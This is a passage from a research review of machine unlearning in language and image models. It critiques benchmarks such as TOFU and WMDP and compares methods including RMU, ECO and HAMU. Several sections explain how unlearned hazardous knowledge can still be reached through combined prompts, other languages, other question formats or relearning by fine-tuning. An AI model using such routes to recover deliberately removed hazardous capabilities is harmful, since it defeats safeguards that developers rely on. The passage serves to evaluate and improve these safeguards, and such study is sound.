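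TOFU's forget quality score doesn't reward this filter. The reference model was never trained on the removed authors, but it still invents answers to questions about them, so a model that always refuses is easy to distinguish from it. Thaker and colleagues point out that the filter even makes the truth ratio undefined, because every answer containing the name has a probability of zero. Whether an invented answer is better than a refusal depends on the purpose, and false statements about a private person could be worse than no answer.

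WMDP again has fixed labels, the options A to D, which allow other shortcuts. ECO trains a classifier to recognise forget questions and scrambles the model's input when it detects one. On WMDP, the testing software adds a line naming the subject before each question, and the names of many retained subjects include the word "college". The classifier had learned to rely on that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, its accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

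### Documents that stand for a subject

The TOFU benchmark supplies every example the model should forget. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding those examples is a separate problem, which the benchmark doesn't test. A person who asks for deletion may appear in news stories, court records and other people's posts, under several spellings. The supplied examples may therefore cover only part of what the person wants removed, as with the boy and girl images.

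WMDP's forget documents only approximate its subject. A classifier that Thaker and colleagues trained on those documents did no better than chance at recognising WMDP questions, probably because research papers look so different from exam questions. A third benchmark, RWKU, supplies no documents. The developer gets a celebrity's name and has to generate text about them.

The retain set can also contain the removed facts. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, used a version of TOFU whose retain set includes paraphrases of all 400 forget examples, and they counted a larger error on the forget set as better forgetting. But a model fine-tuned on that retain set would still learn about the removed authors from the paraphrases, so an unlearning method meant to match retraining should forget very little.

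### Training without the material

Retraining a language model to remove knowledge it learned in its original training is rarely possible. Thaker and colleagues note that outsiders often can't get the training data, and that retraining would cost too much even if they could. The closest substitute for a retrained model is one whose developer left the material out from the start.

Li and colleagues describe this approach, called data filtering, as another way to reduce misuse. It is not unlearning, because the developer never edits a model that has already learned from the material.

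Filtering training data may leave much of an ability in place, just as a 20-class ResNet18 retrained without any sea images still labelled most seas correctly. A language model with ordinary programming and networking skills might likewise infer much of what hacking requires, even if its training data contained no cyberattack material. A filter on a huge collection of text would probably also miss some of what it should remove.

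An unlearned model that matched such a filtered model would meet the retraining standard, but it would disappoint a developer who wanted to remove the ability to hack.

### Other ways of asking

An image classifier receives a picture and returns a label, but people can ask a language model about the same fact in many ways. Unlearning that works for one way of asking may fail for another. Thaker and colleagues deliberately made only small changes to the standard questions rather than using clever attacks.

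One test on TOFU combined two questions in a single prompt, one about a removed author and one about a retained author. The reference model made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to say that it doesn't know refused both. ECO sometimes answered both correctly, including the one it should have forgotten, but more often refused both. Gradient ascent, which looked weaker on single questions, answered the question about the retained author nearly as well in the combined prompt as it did when asked that question alone.

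One test replaced a wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget documents, and left the correct option in place. The original model generally did better on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. But a model unlearned with RMU, the method that replaced CUT in later versions of the WMDP paper, did much worse. Its accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU, to nearly the level of guessing. The unlearned model seems to have learned to fail whenever certain words appear, even in questions unrelated to hazards.

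Whether a model appears to have forgotten something also depends on the format of the questions. Thaker and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had trained with sentence completions to forget the Harry Potter books. It still correctly answered multiple-choice questions about them.

A user can also question the model in another language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning in one language carries over to others, often more strongly when the languages share a script or family. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) extends the test to 174 languages and includes a reference model trained only on the retained facts. When researchers taught a model facts in one language and translated only the questions, the model had measurable access to the facts in all 173 other languages. When they translated the answers too, the number fell to between 36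 and 117, depending on the training language and model.

The languages that gained most from the teaching also lost most from unlearning. With the SimNPO method, the rank correlation between gain and loss was 0.98 or 0.99 when only the questions were translated, and between 0.71 and 0.86 when the answers were translated too. Part of this correlation is automatic, because gain and loss are both measured from the same score after teaching. According to the paper, matching rankings also don't show complete forgetting. A method could remove half of the knowledge in every language and still have a correlation of 1.

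### Damage to neighbouring subjects

In the aquarium fish test, an average over all retained classes hid severe damage to the other fish. MMLU's average hides the same kind of damage. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy in percent. Thaker and colleagues took these figures from a later version of the WMDP paper.

| Subject | Original | RMU | Selective Synaptic Dampening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MMLU subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 40.7 |
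| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 46.5 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 38.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 52.0 |

After RMU, average accuracy is only one point lower, but accuracy on virology, a subject that WMDP was supposed to leave alone, has fallen to the level of guessing. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with CUT and suggest that the retain data may be partly responsible, since general Wikipedia text does little to help the method distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary virology. They had collected retain documents on biology and computing, but CUT worked better without them because training on closely related text tended to restore the knowledge that CUT had removed.

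TOFU measures the same effect on three groups of questions, each less closely related to the forgotten data than the last. Maini and colleagues removed ten invented authors from Llama-2 with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Answers about the other invented authors got worse fastest, answers about real authors declined more slowly, and answers about general facts hardly changed. An average of the three groups would have understated the harm to answers about the other invented authors.

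### What returns after further training

Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the model's weights can still teach it the hazardous material again after CUT, and that fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data. The question for unlearning is whether a model relearns the knowledge more easily than one that never had it.

Song, Guo and Lin (2026) wanted an artificial beginner that students could teach. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, they made Mistral-7B forget some of what it knew about Python and measured its recovery. They had 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 topics and chose 16 of the topics to remove. They unlearned between 10% and 50% of the questions on those topics and tested the model on 730 other questions.

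The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% after the lightest unlearning and below 50% when at least 40% of the questions were unlearned. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the unlearned questions and their answers. In a second version, they trained it on another language model's explanations of its mistakes. Both versions raised accuracy at every level of unlearning, but neither restored the original 85%, and the shortfall was larger after heavier unlearning.

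The experiment has no control model that was never trained on Python. A few hundred questions and answers would teach that model something too, because Python questions share general rules and training on some helps with others. Mistral's recovery could therefore come from new learning as well as retained knowledge. In the audit by Dehghani and colleagues, retrained networks similarly came to recognise classes they had never trained on.

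TOFU would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could fine-tune an unlearned model on ten questions about a removed author and then ask it the other ten. An author's birthplace reveals little about the parents' jobs, so the model couldn't work out most of the remaining answers from the first ten. Running the same test on the retrained reference model would show how many it could guess anyway.

### The same methods on images and text

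Few studies run the same unlearning methods on both CIFAR and text, and those few differ from the main image tests in important ways. None of the studies below tests a method both on removing a whole CIFAR-100 class and on TOFU or WMDP.

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* compares nine existing unlearning methods on aquarium fish in a 20-class ResNet18 and on toxic sentences in RoBERTa. Cheng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, as a classifier, and the aim in the text task was to undo wrong labels on those sentences. The table shows the percentage of forget examples that still received their old label. GDR adjusts the gradients when forgetting and retaining conflict.

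| Method | Aquarium fish | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 0.0 | 42.9 |
| SalUn | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| SCRUB | 4.5 | 56.2 |
| GDR | 4.9 | 20.5 |
| Munba | 33.8 | 51.1 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 37.4 | 67.8 |
| L1-sparse | 55.9 | 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 70.5 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7 | 50.0 |

SCRUB falls from third place to eighth, while SalUn and GDR do well on both tasks. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.38, and with only nine methods it would have to reach about 0.7 to be clearly more than chance. Rankings by accuracy on closely related test examples agree somewhat better between the tasks, with a correlation of 0.62. RoBERTa had only two labels to choose from here, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that write free text.

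Chen and colleagues do test such a model, and they also vary how closely the forget set resembles the retain set. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the loss on the two sets. A small change $\Delta w$ to the weights changes the losses by about $g_f \cdot \Delta w$ and $g_r \cdot \Delta w$. Their method, HAMU, looks for a change of length at most $R$ that raises the forget loss by at least $Q$ and lowers the retain loss as much as possible. The overlap $\kappa = g_f \cdot g_r$ measures how hard this is. If

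$$\kappa > \|g_r\|\sqrt{\|g_f\|^2 - Q^2/R^2}$$

then every step that forgets enough also harms the retain set. With gradients of length 1 and $Q$ equal to half of $R$, the limit is 0.87, so harm is unavoidable when the two gradients are less than 30 degrees apart.

One experiment started with a forget set containing one complete CIFAR-10 class, then replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it with random training images. The overlap rose almost linearly with the share of random images, with a correlation of 0.99. With the complete class, gradient difference was the only existing method that raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss at the same time. With three quarters random images, no existing method did both to a useful degree. With a completely random set, even HAMU couldn't separate the two losses.

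This ordering depends on what counts as forgetting. A model retrained without a random part of CIFAR-10 still labels most of the removed images correctly, so if the goal is to match that model, a large rise in forget loss would be a mistake. The case Chen and colleagues call hardest is hard mainly because they want the loss to rise.

On Llama-2 and TOFU, gradient difference was again the only existing method that improved both losses, so this part of the ranking held for both images and text. But it didn't hold when Chen and colleagues switched to AdamW, a standard optimiser that speeds up training. Gradient difference then cut Llama-2's model utility from 0.78 to 0.19, while SCRUB cut it only to 0.58. SCRUB's results on images also depended on the length of the run, as it failed to forget the complete class in five passes but was one of the two better existing methods over 25.

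Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, also use CIFAR-10 and a TOFU-style task, but they compare starting points rather than methods. Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. They report that unlearning works better after the jump, for both images and text. In one CIFAR-10 test with a simple network, SCRUB left 25.1% of the removed images correctly labelled when it started before the jump and 3.7% when it started after. The forget set was 15% of the images in two classes, so a network retrained without them would still recognise most of them, and 3.7% is probably much too low.

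*CLEAR* (2024) tests whether the ranking of unlearning methods on text alone or images alone predicts their ranking on a model that handles both. It uses TOFU for text and pictures of faces for images. The rank correlation with the combined task was 0.7 for text and 0.2 for images. RMU's retain score was 0.59 on text alone and zero on the combined task.
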